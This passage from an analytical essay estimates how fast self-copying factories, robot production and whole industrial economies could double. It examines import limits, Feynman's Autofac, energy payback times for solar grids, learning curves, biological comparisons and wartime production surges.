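The mass of imports matters most in space, where freight is expensive. Freitas and Merkle note that 96 per cent closure cuts the imported mass to a twenty-fifth. On Earth, the main concern is the value of imports, because paying for them can slow growth considerably even when suppliers can deliver as much as the factory needs. Suppose each machine makes one new machine a year. Every new machine contains $30,000 of imports, so the owners must sell 60 per cent of the output to pay for them, which leaves 40 per cent for growth. Before accounting for wear, the growth rate falls from 1 to 0.4 a year, and the doubling time rises from 0.7 to 1.7 years. If automation then halved the price of the metal parts, imports would make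 up three-quarters of the machine's value, and growth would fall to 0.25 a year.

Chips are the hardest part to replace. Freitas and Merkle give the example of a chip-making machine that weighs several tonnes, about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips inside it. Adding a chip plant to a seed factory would therefore greatly increase the factory's mass while hardly changing its closure by mass, so it makes sense for a small factory to import chips.

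### When imported parts run short

A plan hosted by the National Space Society describes a space factory that makes 100,000 tonnes of components a year for solar power satellites, mostly from lunar material. About 4,400 tonnes of that come from Earth. If the factory doubled ten times and its import share stayed the same, it would need 4.5 million tonnes from Earth every year.

If outside suppliers can provide a fixed amount each year, the number of doublings before the supply runs short is

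log₂(yearly supply / amount needed at the start).

A supply of a thousand times the initial need allows 10 doublings, and a million times allows 20. After that, the factory adds the same number of machines each year, so its percentage growth falls steadily. If the supply grows, the factory's growth rate eventually falls to that of the supply. Suppose the factory doubles every year, while its suppliers start with a thousand times its needs and expand by 10 per cent a year. The factory outgrows its suppliers after about 11.6 years and then doubles only about every seven years.

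If a factory has a fixed supply of imports, halving the imports needed per machine allows one more doubling. Raising closure by mass (the share of a machine's mass that the factory makes itself) from 95 to 99 per cent cuts imports per machine to a fifth, which allows 2.3 more doublings. The factory can keep doubling every year only if engineers halve the imports per machine every year, and the same applies to the remaining human work.

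Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, deals with this limit by using imported electronics sparingly. In his simulation, four robots land on an asteroid with a supply of several thousand circuit modules. They build the rest of each new robot from local material and multiply to 3,000 in about 9.6 doublings. They also use 18th- and 19th-century technology to make over 23,500 other machines and tools, which rely on simple mechanical programs instead of chips. The simulated project turns the asteroid into the frame of a space station in 12 years.

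Once the modules ran out, these robots could still build simple machines but no more robots. Regular deliveries would let the robot population grow, but only to a limit. If 1,000 modules arrived each year and each robot lasted ten years, the population could never exceed 10,000.

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) proposes a human-operated factory that makes its own simple machines and imports the most complicated ones. Astronauts would run it on Mars or Mercury, and people on Earth would probably run a lunar version remotely. Shubov describes it as much easier to build than a fully autonomous factory, which he notes nobody has yet built.

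But a factory that needs human operators is still limited by labour. Shubov expects the crew to grow with the factory, and thinks a factory that doubles in under a year could become a large colony within two decades. If it started with 20 operators and the number of operators per machine stayed the same, it would need about 21 million operators after 20 doublings. The design could therefore make starting easier, but it could not sustain hypergrowth for long unless each operator managed more and more machines.

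RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer invented at the University of Bath, was a practical test of partial self-copying. It builds objects from melted plastic and can print many of its own parts. Jones and colleagues chose this process because, unlike milling, it needs little force and no massive base. They rejected processes that use lasers or inkjet heads because the printer probably couldn't make either. Owners buy the remaining components, which the designers chose to be cheap and widely available, and assemble the printer by hand. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) measures the printer's self-manufacture by counting parts and discusses the limits of that measure.

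Jones and colleagues estimate that there were about 4,500 RepRaps after two and a half years. If they started from a single machine, their number doubled every ten or eleven weeks. This shows how fast a partly self-made machine can spread when motors, electronics and people willing to assemble it are already plentiful, but it isn't evidence that the printers multiplied mainly by copying themselves. According to Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016), only a tiny percentage of owners print other printers, and a mass-produced model costs much less than a home-made one. On Earth, then, a seed factory has to compete with specialised factories that already make the same machine more cheaply.

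### A machine shop in a metal shed

The engineer Carl Feynman argues in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) that AI has removed the main obstacle to a small seed factory. A machine shop could always make nearly all its own parts, given steel and a skilled machinist, and he thinks software can now replace the machinist. His proposed Autofac is a shed about a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms. It contains a small two-armed robot, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a grinder, an oven, and tools for making wire, screws, motors and ball bearings. An AI in a distant data centre controls it and asks people for help when it gets stuck.

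To estimate the copying time, Feynman took the price of the tools in a full-size machine shop, subtracted the cost of the steel, and treated the rest as wages. This gave about one year of a machinist's work, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then made three adjustments. The robot works around the clock, which divides the time by four. It is clumsier than a person, which doubles it. The whole shop is a fifth of normal size, which he says makes it five times faster. The result is

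1 year × 1/4 × 2 × 1/5 = 1/10 of a year,

or about five weeks. Feynman has also credited shorter-lived equipment with part of the gain, but this calculation has no factor for it.

The original estimate of one year matches both Binder's doubling time and NASA's provisional figure. This is weak confirmation, because the three figures measure different things. Binder counts the capital in mines and power stations, whereas Feynman's shop receives steel and electricity from outside. Feynman's method could also understate the work, because toolmakers buy bearings and castings from specialised factories, and a general machine shop might need many more hours to make them. He acknowledges that he may have overlooked some highly productive machine.

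Wear is a smaller problem. *Self replication changes* points out that growth depends on how long machines last as well as on how fast they copy themselves. Feynman expects an Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wears out, which would let the population grow almost as fast as if the machines lasted for ever. If each one failed after two copies, the population would still grow by 62 per cent per copying period and double in about seven and a half weeks. If each failed after one, the population would not grow. A machine that copies itself quickly can therefore be quite flimsy, which supports the case for cheap, short-lived equipment.

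A lack of imported materials would stop the growth much sooner than wear would. Feynman calculates that 92 per cent of the material is steel, 6 per cent is lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent is everything else, including the electronics. He proposes to supply all the non-steel items in a "starter pack" of about a kilogram. But by his percentages, the non-steel share of a 60-kilogram delivery is nearly five kilograms, so the pack can be that light only if the lubricant comes from somewhere else.

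He plans to have a thousand Autofacs after one year and a billion after three, which would require a billion starter packs. Suppliers would have to deliver half a billion of them in the last five weeks, or about 14 million a day. If suppliers could make only a million packs a year, the doubling would stop after about 20 months, at roughly 100,000 machines. The number of Autofacs would then grow by a million a year and take about a thousand years to reach a billion.

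A system that made its own steel would have to be much larger. A small mass of molten steel loses heat too quickly, so Feynman guesses that a furnace must hold at least a cubic metre. He calculates that a mill with a furnace this size could supply 15,000 Autofacs, so a system that made its own steel efficiently would be an industrial town with thousands of small sheds. It would also need human help. Feynman recognises that the help per machine must fall exponentially as the number of machines grows, and he isn't sure how to keep the AI updated with what people teach it.

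### What happens when machines shrink

The largest gain in Feynman's calculation comes from making the machine smaller. He argues that a smaller machine with the same proportions and speed of movement finishes sooner because everything travels a shorter distance, but he acknowledges that motors and ovens scale less well. The table shows how long different steps take when the machine and the work are both a fifth of normal size.

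| Step | Time compared with full size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving parts and tools | 1/5 | Same speed over a fifth of the distance |
| Cutting metal | 1/5 | 1/125 of the metal, removed at 1/25 of the rate |
| Heating a part all the way through | 1/25 | Time rises with the square of thickness |
| Tempering steel | About the same | Changes inside the metal depend on temperature |
| Recognising parts and planning | About the same | Same number of parts and decisions |

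So the argument works for machining, which is most of what the Autofac does, but not for every step. If a fifth of the copying time is spent on steps that do not get faster, shrinking the shop cuts the total to 36 per cent of the original instead of 20, or over nine weeks instead of five. If half the time is spent on such steps, copying takes almost 16 weeks. Some of them could overlap with machining, which would shorten these times.

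Precision gets harder too. A gap of 10 micrometres between two moving parts becomes a gap of 2, while dust and metal chips stay the same size. Shrinking a cutting machine also reduces its power use by a factor of 25 but its mass by a factor of 125, so a tonne of small machines needs five times as much power as a tonne of full-size ones. Power stations do not benefit from shrinking in the same way. Feynman himself recommends one giant windmill for a group of Autofacs.

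The most serious drawback of small shops is their need for imported electronics. A full-size shop weighs as much as 125 small ones, but the small ones need 125 sets of cameras, sensors and motor controllers. If these parts can't shrink much, a tonne of small machines contains up to 125 times as much imported electronics as a tonne of large ones. With a fixed supply of electronics, total machine mass would then stop growing about seven doublings earlier.

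Small machines also make small products. Feynman's solution is to multiply the machines at the smallest size and then build a series of larger ones at the end. This is sound in principle, because larger machines copy themselves more slowly and the enlargement happens only once. But the five-week figure then applies to an industry that makes miniature machines, and industry of normal size would grow more slowly.

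### Simple machines or specialised ones

A designer can reduce imports by choosing machines that are easier to make, though these usually perform worse. Hydraulic robots, for example, need less copper and fewer power electronics than electric ones, because a single large pump can drive many robots and a small motor on a valve can control a powerful joint. But they waste more energy, so the factory needs more power. The factory could also use the older production methods in Binder's calculations, which need more labour but less machinery.

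Shubov gives figures for a similar choice in electricity generation. The colony would have to import a potassium-vapour turbine from Earth, but it could make Stirling engines, which are simpler heat engines and much easier to manufacture. A 10-megawatt nuclear plant for use in space would weigh 11 kilograms per kilowatt with the turbine and 21 with a Stirling engine, so the colony would nearly double the plant's mass by making its own engines.

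Whether a simpler design is worthwhile depends on how scarce imports are. Suppose a specialised factory doubles every year and its suppliers can support five doublings, while a simpler factory doubles every two years but needs only a hundredth of the imports. After five years, the specialised factory is 32 times its original size and the simpler one is less than 6 times. The specialised factory then grows by a fixed amount each year, and the simpler one overtakes it about 17 and a half years from the start. Simplicity therefore makes most sense on an asteroid or in a country under embargo. With good access to world markets, it would mostly slow growth.

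In *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced production would rely more on specialised machines than on humanoid robots, which he considers too costly, clumsy and slow for mass production. One robot hand on sale in 2022 cost €110,000, several times what Binder assumes for a whole robot.

Drexler imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots could each make complete products, or 1,000 simple devices could form a chain, each making one motion and passing the product on. At equal speed, both arrangements make the same number of products. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as many products for the same money.

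This advantage depends on volume. On his assumptions, the chain costs as much as ten robots. If a robot takes one second per motion, ten robots working continuously make about 315,000 products a year, whereas the chain can make 315 million. Below 315,000 identical products a year, the robots are cheaper. Feynman's small robot therefore suits a seed factory that needs a dozen lathes, while Drexler's long chain suits a later stage of growth, when an industry makes millions of electric motors.

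The chain also requires a longer list of parts, because somebody has to design and build 1,000 different devices. Drexler expects AI to do most of the design, and computer-controlled tools and 3D printers to make the parts. He thinks automating the design of production machinery matters more than building robots that imitate people. He gives low priority to automating rare tasks that need human adaptability, such as assembling one-off machines, and accepts that people may still do some of them. This approach could greatly reduce labour without eliminating it, so the limit set by the remaining human work would still apply.

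The amount of design work is the main reason to take Shubov's argument seriously. He thinks that designing and testing just the system for shaping and assembling parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. Engineers would need to do this only once, since every later copy could use the same plans. If AI did most of the design work cheaply, a seed factory could begin with a few general machines and add specialised ones as its output grew enough to justify them.

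## How short the doubling time could become

Binder's estimate of about one doubling a year assumes production methods much like today's. In a Forethought research note, Davidson and Hadshar look further ahead, to technology that improves as industry grows, and expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year. Finally, nanotechnology, very small machinery that can build a wide range of structures, shortens the copying time to weeks or days.

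They expect this order because thinking is easier to automate than physical work. Office work leaves plenty of written records that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Developers can also run millions of copies of an AI as soon as they have trained it, but building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

### Ten times the output from human workers

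In the first stage, workers would wear phones or other sensors so that an AI could watch them work and advise each of them in real time. The AI would also redesign processes and coordinate large projects. This would raise the limit *L*/*h* set by human labour, because each product would take fewer hours and more people would do manual work. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three estimates.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
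|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | In mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | A firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People move from office jobs that AI has taken over |

The product is 12, which they round down to 10.

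The first factor requires almost everyone to match the best worker in about 740. Advice could bring workers closer to that level in jobs where skill and planning matter most, but would help less in jobs that depend mainly on strength or dexterity. Davidson and Hadshar add that AI might help people exceed today's best performance.

The second factor probably overlaps with the first, since better workers make some firms more productive. Other firms are more productive because they have better equipment, which AI advice could not supply quickly. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using two standard deviations for firms instead of three.

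They give no data for the third factor. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving office workers into manual jobs could not double the manual workforce. If 30 per cent of workers had office jobs and all of them switched, the number of manual workers would rise by 43 per cent.

The multiplication also leaves out machines. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, provide four times as much labour, but with the same equipment this raises output only 2.5-fold under the standard production function. A threefold gain from better management brings the total to 7.6-fold. With 43 per cent more workers and the middle of each range for the other two factors, the total is about fivefold. Some plants would gain much less. For example, a power station already at full output could not generate more electricity even if its operators got better advice.

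A tenfold rise in output is 3.3 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar think it could happen within a few years, and if it took three, output would double every 11 months. That would be hypergrowth without any new robots, but it would end when workers reached their limits. Even a fivefold rise would be 2.3 doublings, and the extra output could be used to build robots. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that directing workers so closely might take away some of their freedom.

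### How soon a robot pays for itself

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar check their estimate from US manufacturing data by calculating how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot does three times as much work by running day and night, and that its output doubles again because AI controls it as well as the best workers control their own bodies. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months.

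Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse get a similar result in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They start from a salary of $50,000, multiply it by five because a robot can work longer hours, and subtract $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and wear. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in less than six months.

The time to double the number of robots would be longer, because the industry would also need new factories. Today's price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, since the factory will make robots for many years. If manufacturers spread that cost over ten years, an industry that doubles every year must recover it ten times as fast. With a share *c* of the price going to factories and equipment, and money in thousands of dollars, the doubling time *T* in years satisfies

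240 × *T* = 100 × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × 10/*T*].

If *c* is a fifth, the doubling time is 1.1 years; if it is a half, 1.6 years; and if the entire price goes to factories, 2 years. This agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to two years. They suppose that cheap AI could also halve the cost of building robots by replacing human thinking, which brings their estimate to about a year or less. They trust this method less than the manufacturing data, and end the same appendix with a looser range of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

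Payback times also depend on today's wages, and plentiful robots would make manual work much cheaper. At Binder's estimate of 8 per cent of present wages, the robot in the example would earn $19,000 a year and take over five years to recover $100,000. Its price would fall too, by an amount that depends on how much labour, steel and electricity go into making it. The five-month payback therefore explains why firms would rush to buy the first capable robots, but it is weak evidence about how fast robots could multiply later. Input-output tables are better evidence because they count the physical inputs.

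### Learning from production

The cost of a manufactured product tends to fall by about the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called a learning curve, or Wright's law. Davidson and Hadshar use it to project how much faster robots could multiply as industry gained experience. If robots and other machines took half as many resources to make, the same industry could build twice as many, and its growth rate would double. They have no reliable learning curve for robots, so they collect figures from other industries.

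| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

From these they guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. The figures are not all comparable. Those for agriculture, chips and the whole economy relate costs to cumulative research spending instead of units produced, so using them for robots assumes that cumulative research spending doubles whenever the number of robots does.

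Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the copying time halves with every three doublings of production. Each doubling then takes 79 per cent as long as the one before, so the first four take 1, 0.79, 0.63 and 0.5 years. The copying time must fall 52-fold to reach one week. That takes about 17 doublings, during which production grows about 140,000-fold. The next table repeats the calculation for other learning rates.

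| Doublings of production needed to halve the copying time | Growth in production before copying takes a week | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52-fold | 2.0 |
| 3 | 140,000-fold | 4.8 |
| 5 | 380 million-fold | 7.6 |
| 10 | 140 million billion-fold | 14.6 |

The last row would not fit on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion robots that used as little energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots built by 2025, which they put at under 100,000. If the copying time starts at a year and halves with every three doublings, a billionfold expansion would reduce it to about nine hours. If it halves with every five doublings, it would fall to about six days, and if it halves with every doubling, to 0.03 seconds. No factory could copy itself that fast, so the copying time must level off long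 before then.

How short an industry's doubling time becomes depends as much on the industry's current size as on its learning rate. Humanoid robot production has almost all its growth ahead of it, while mining, steel and electricity are already huge industries. Forethought estimates that world energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, or by about 12 doublings. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, these industries would still take about 25 days to double at the end of that growth. If it halves after every five, they would take 73 days. Davidson and Hadshar concede that one type of equipment with a poor learning curve could hold back the rest. In Binder's calculation, a fast-growing economy would spend only 1.4 per cent of its output on robots, so the learning curves for its other machines and buildings matter far more.

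Small differences in the slope also compound over many doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply to robots the 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling seen in solar panels. A 100,000-fold rise in robot production, to a billion a year, would then cut the price from $100,000 to about $2,500. They also report that solar prices have fallen more than 200-fold while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. Taken at face value, those figures work out to a fall of 27 per cent per doubling, which would bring the robot's price down to $500.

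Learning curves measure cost, and some costs can fall without production getting faster. A cheaper furnace lining, for example, still has to warm up slowly to avoid cracking. Curves can also flatten as a technology approaches its limits, until research provides a new technology. The cost of firewood probably changed little over thousands of years, even as use grew, until people mechanised logging.

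It is unclear how AI would change the curve. If AI learned ten times as much from every robot it built, it would reach any given cost after a tenth as much production, or 3.3 fewer doublings of total output. Each later doubling would still cut costs by the same percentage as before. AI might do better by replacing trial and error with theory. Modern engineers can calculate the strength of a rope bridge before they build it, while early builders might have needed many failures to find a safe design.

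Learning from failures that take a long time to appear would be harder to speed up. If a bearing tends to crack after a year of use, accelerated testing and simulation may reveal the flaw early, but otherwise engineers have to wait. At one doubling a month, industry would grow about 4,000-fold during that year and install the faulty bearing throughout its new equipment. Such waits could therefore limit learning just when the curve predicts the fastest growth.

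### The limit set by energy

Physical limits provide a check on these projections. It takes energy to build the panels, power lines and batteries that supply more energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if its owners used all its output to make more panels, growth could not exceed

*r* = 1 / payback time.

In this example, the energy that goes into each panel limits the continuous growth rate to 0.1 a day, or a doubling every 6.9 days. Better robots cannot overcome this limit unless they also reduce that energy.

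In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder extends the idea to other industries. He uses American input-output tables to calculate how long each industry would take to produce the amount of its own product needed, directly or indirectly, to make its equipment. He again assumes robot labour, plants that run day and night, and no facilities for human workers.

| Industry | Payback with current energy sources | Payback with electrification and solar power |
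|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With ordinary solar farms, electricity is the bottleneck. The whole economy could then grow at a rate of at most 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 using current energy sources.

These payback times set an upper limit on growth, and the real rate can be far lower. With current energy sources, each industry in the table could double in under a month if it needed only its own product. The whole economy would take about seven months, because each industry also needs the products of the others. Binder finds that even if energy cost nothing, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which means doubling every five and a half months.

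### A solar grid built to last a year

Binder then asks how short the energy payback could become if engineers designed solar power for fast copying. Most of the saving in his design comes from using less material. His panels need to last only one year, so they can be lighter than ordinary panels, which have to survive outdoors for 25. Making materials more efficiently could not save much energy, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum for turning ore into metal.

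The panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. It has two layers of perovskite, a class of light-absorbing crystals. Each layer is half a micrometre thick and captures a different part of the spectrum. At a sunny site, the film would generate an average of 40 watts per square metre and produce as much energy as was used to make it in about 28 hours.

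A usable system also needs cables, converters and storage. Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 per cent of the electricity put into them, but their main ingredient needs little processing. The time the complete system takes to generate the energy used to build it depends mostly on how far the power has to travel.

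| Transmission distance | Payback with present energy use per kilogram | Payback at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 km | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1,000 km | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

At 1,000 km, cables, converters and towers account for almost two-thirds of the energy, and the panels for about a sixth.

The factories that make all this take energy to build as well. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, contains as much energy as passes through it in 16 days. Spread over decades of production, that would hardly matter. But in an economy growing at a rate *r*, the average machine is only 1/*r* days old, so the cell adds 16*r* to each unit of energy it uses directly. Summing over 36 processes, Binder finds that the payback for the 1,000 km system rises from 10.4 days to 10.4 + 154*r*. Since *r* cannot exceed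 1 divided by the payback, the limit satisfies

154*r*² + 10.4*r* = 1,

which gives *r* = 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Delays lengthen it further, since energy committed 16 days early counts double in an economy that doubles every 16 days. With the time needed to process materials and build the factories included, the shortest possible doubling time is 16 days.

The 13-day doubling time depends on some optimistic assumptions. Binder estimates that most factories would take two to three weeks to build, and at most five. He designed the factories and estimated these times with the help of the AI model Claude, and nobody has built such plants. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, he calculates, the doubling time would be 32 days. His equations also give about 32 days if every light factory took five and a half months to build, and roughly two months if both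 changes are made. So even if Binder's figures for the factories were considerably too low, the energy limit would allow growth much faster than one doubling a year.

Some of the technology does not yet exist at the necessary scale. No manufacturer mass-produces the two-layer perovskite cells, whose efficiency has reached 28 per cent in the laboratory. The battery relies on a cheap catalyst that must last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. Simpler catalysts would reduce the battery's efficiency from 55 to about 50 per cent. If the panels lasted only three months, a factory doubling every 16 days would grow only about 2 per cent more slowly, because most of its panels would be newer than that.

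Materials and land would limit how long growth at this speed could last. At one doubling every 16 days, the system would supply 100 terawatts, about five and a half times present world power, in about six weeks. By then it would have used up known reserves of iodine and caesium. Binder suggests that seawater could supply more iodine and that other panel designs could avoid caesium. But after a few more doublings, about four and a half months after the start, the system would cover all the land on Earth. Doubling times of weeks could therefore occur only in a short final phase of growth, unless industry expanded into the oceans or space.

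Binder's 16-day estimate is good evidence that energy need not limit industry to one doubling a year, though he doesn't claim that a whole economy could double that fast. He expects mining and smelting to keep up, but he thinks that chips, robots and vehicles could limit growth more tightly than energy does. They have longer supply chains and more complicated production methods, so their minimum copying times are hard to work out from physics. The whole economy could still take many months to double.

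### What living things prove

Organisms already copy themselves much faster than any factory could with present methods.

| Organism | Time to double in good conditions |
|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | Under 10 minutes |
| Fastest single-celled algae | A couple of hours |
| Fruit flies | About a day |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | Under 2 days |
| Rats | About 6 weeks |

Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies as their main comparison because flies have brains and can make complicated movements. At 29°C, a fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survives, one pair becomes 202 adults in eight days. Flies show that a machine with sensors, moving parts and a control system can copy itself within days. But flies are weak, and nobody can program a fly's brain like a computer, so Davidson and Hadshar offer rats as a more cautious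 comparison.

But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, much as a factory might receive refined materials and fuel, so their growth rates don't account for most of the supply chain. Duckweed is a fairer comparison because it uses sunlight to build itself from water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. It shows that a solar-powered system with high closure can double in under two days.

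Duckweed can do this because it needs little from its materials. It is soft and mostly water, and it forms at ordinary temperatures, whereas an industrial economy needs steel and has to move power over long distances. As Binder points out, algae can't generate electricity or form strong, lasting structures, so they couldn't power an economy. An organism also makes only more of itself, while a self-copying industry must make every kind of machine it uses.

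Davidson and Hadshar, like Feynman, suggest that small machines could multiply first and then switch to building larger ones, following AI instructions or something like instinct. But nobody has shown that machines as simple as the fastest-reproducing organisms could build a chip factory, and every ability added for that purpose would probably slow their copying.

Organisms show that replication within days is physically possible, but they don't set a lower limit on the doubling time of an industrial economy. Evolution did not select for the fastest possible factory design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that evolution can't plan ahead, so it can't favor short-term losses to build infrastructure that would speed up growth later.

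Nanotechnology is meant to combine the speed of small organisms with the range of products that industry makes. Davidson and Hadshar argue that smaller machines can work faster, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and can absorb materials more quickly. In the most ambitious version, atomically precise manufacturing, machines would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. Molecular machinery in living cells already builds proteins this way, which proves that some forms of atomically precise manufacturing are possible, but not that it could make motors or power lines.

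Energy would still limit such machines. Binder calculates that a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it over long distances would need about as much energy for its batteries and cables as his solar design does, so it would still take weeks to double. If the economy used power where it was collected, panel thickness would become the main limit, and he can't rule out energy production doubling in several days. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of days or weeks is therefore compatible with known physics. But their third stage has no worked-out design comparable to Binder's solar grid, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for one doubling a year.

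## How fast industries and robot production have expanded

Physics may allow an industry to double within weeks, but real industries have grown far more slowly, even when governments at war paid for everything those industries could make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a detailed study from the research institute Epoch AI, uses this record to estimate how quickly manufacturers could meet demand if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Denain and Rivière start from current growth rates and adjust them based on how past surges in demand affected other industries. They then check the results against the factories, workers and components that robots require. They assume that people run the expansion and that robots do not help to build robots.

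### Robot production so far

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production has grown the fastest, but its trend is the least reliable. Doubling output is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million. Few humanoids can do useful work yet, so most buyers want them for research or publicity, which makes the trend a poor guide to future demand from employers. The starting point is also uncertain, since the market research firm Omdia expected about 13,000 humanoids for 2025 (TechNode, 2026), while its competitor IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026).

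Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds more. Customers buy these robots for inspection and security work, and they now cost as little as $1,600. Robotic arms show that growth can slow once a market matures. Manufacturers already made them in large numbers in the 1990s, and output has risen slowly since, except for a surge in the 2010s when Chinese manufacturing expanded.

If the humanoid trend continued to 2031, makers would produce about 75 million a year, a figure that Denain and Rivière call speculative. Their 2031 projections for drones and wheeled robots also need caution, because they are much higher than the doubling times in the table imply. Denain and Rivière project 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots, but the doubling times give about 73 million and 108 million.

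Humanoid output kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, or about 11,000 a quarter. It counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). At that rate, shipments double about every eight months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Epoch's figure for 2025. IDC's count grew sixfold in 2025, so growth has probably slowed, though IDC and Counterpoint count differently.

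Some forecasts for 2026 were too low and others too high. In April, TrendForce forecast in *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Surge 94% in 2026* (2026) that Chinese output would at most double. AgiBot, the largest maker, planned to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots during the year, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). It had shipped about 14,300 humanoids by the end of September, according to Counterpoint.

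The types of buyers have changed less than the number of humanoids. In the first half of 2026, over 60 per cent of humanoids still went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehousing. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and other public places. Factories and warehouses were still running trials.

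### Growth after a surge in demand

If robots became useful enough to replace many workers, demand for them would rise suddenly. Denain and Rivière look for precedents in six products that governments urgently wanted in wartime. The growth factor in the table is one year's output divided by the previous year's. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Product | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
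|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

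During the Second World War, governments redirected whole economies, and car makers converted their plants to military production. Output of planes and tanks grew for several years, then fell sharply as soon as the orders stopped. The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry to convert, and took four years to build one despite huge government spending. In the Ukraine war, producers of FPV drones, which a pilot flies by video link, started in small workshops rather than factories and reached more than 2 million drones a year. Makers of artillery shells increased production after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, mostly by expanding existing munitions plants.

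The figure for FPV drones looks too low for an industry that grew from workshops to making millions of units. It is close to the recent growth of all drones, 1.29 a year, so it may describe the whole drone market and understate how fast military production rose.

Denain and Rivière conclude that a surge in demand can multiply the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2, a range that excludes the highest case, synthetic rubber, and the lowest, FPV drones. With the same increase, output of quadruped robots would double every 5 to 8 months, and output of arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. The 5-month figure for quadrupeds goes beyond the evidence, because their output already grows 2.3-fold a year and multiplying that by 2.2 gives fivefold yearly growth, faster than any of the six products achieved.

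They are unsure whether the precedents are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so manufacturers could raise more money and would try harder to remove each bottleneck. But investors can't order a car company to stop making cars, as a wartime government can.

### Why one product is weaker evidence than a supply chain

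Production of each of these products grew by drawing steel, electricity, machine tools and workers from the wider economy. Like a seed factory that imports parts, a small industry can double quickly until it needs more than its suppliers can deliver. After that, it can grow only as fast as they do.

IDC put humanoid robot makers' total revenue in 2025 at about $440 million, roughly 1/6,000 of the value US manufacturing adds each year. At constant prices, their revenue could double nine more times and still be less than a tenth of that value. Their output could therefore double every six months for four and a half years by drawing on existing industry, even if industry as a whole barely grew.

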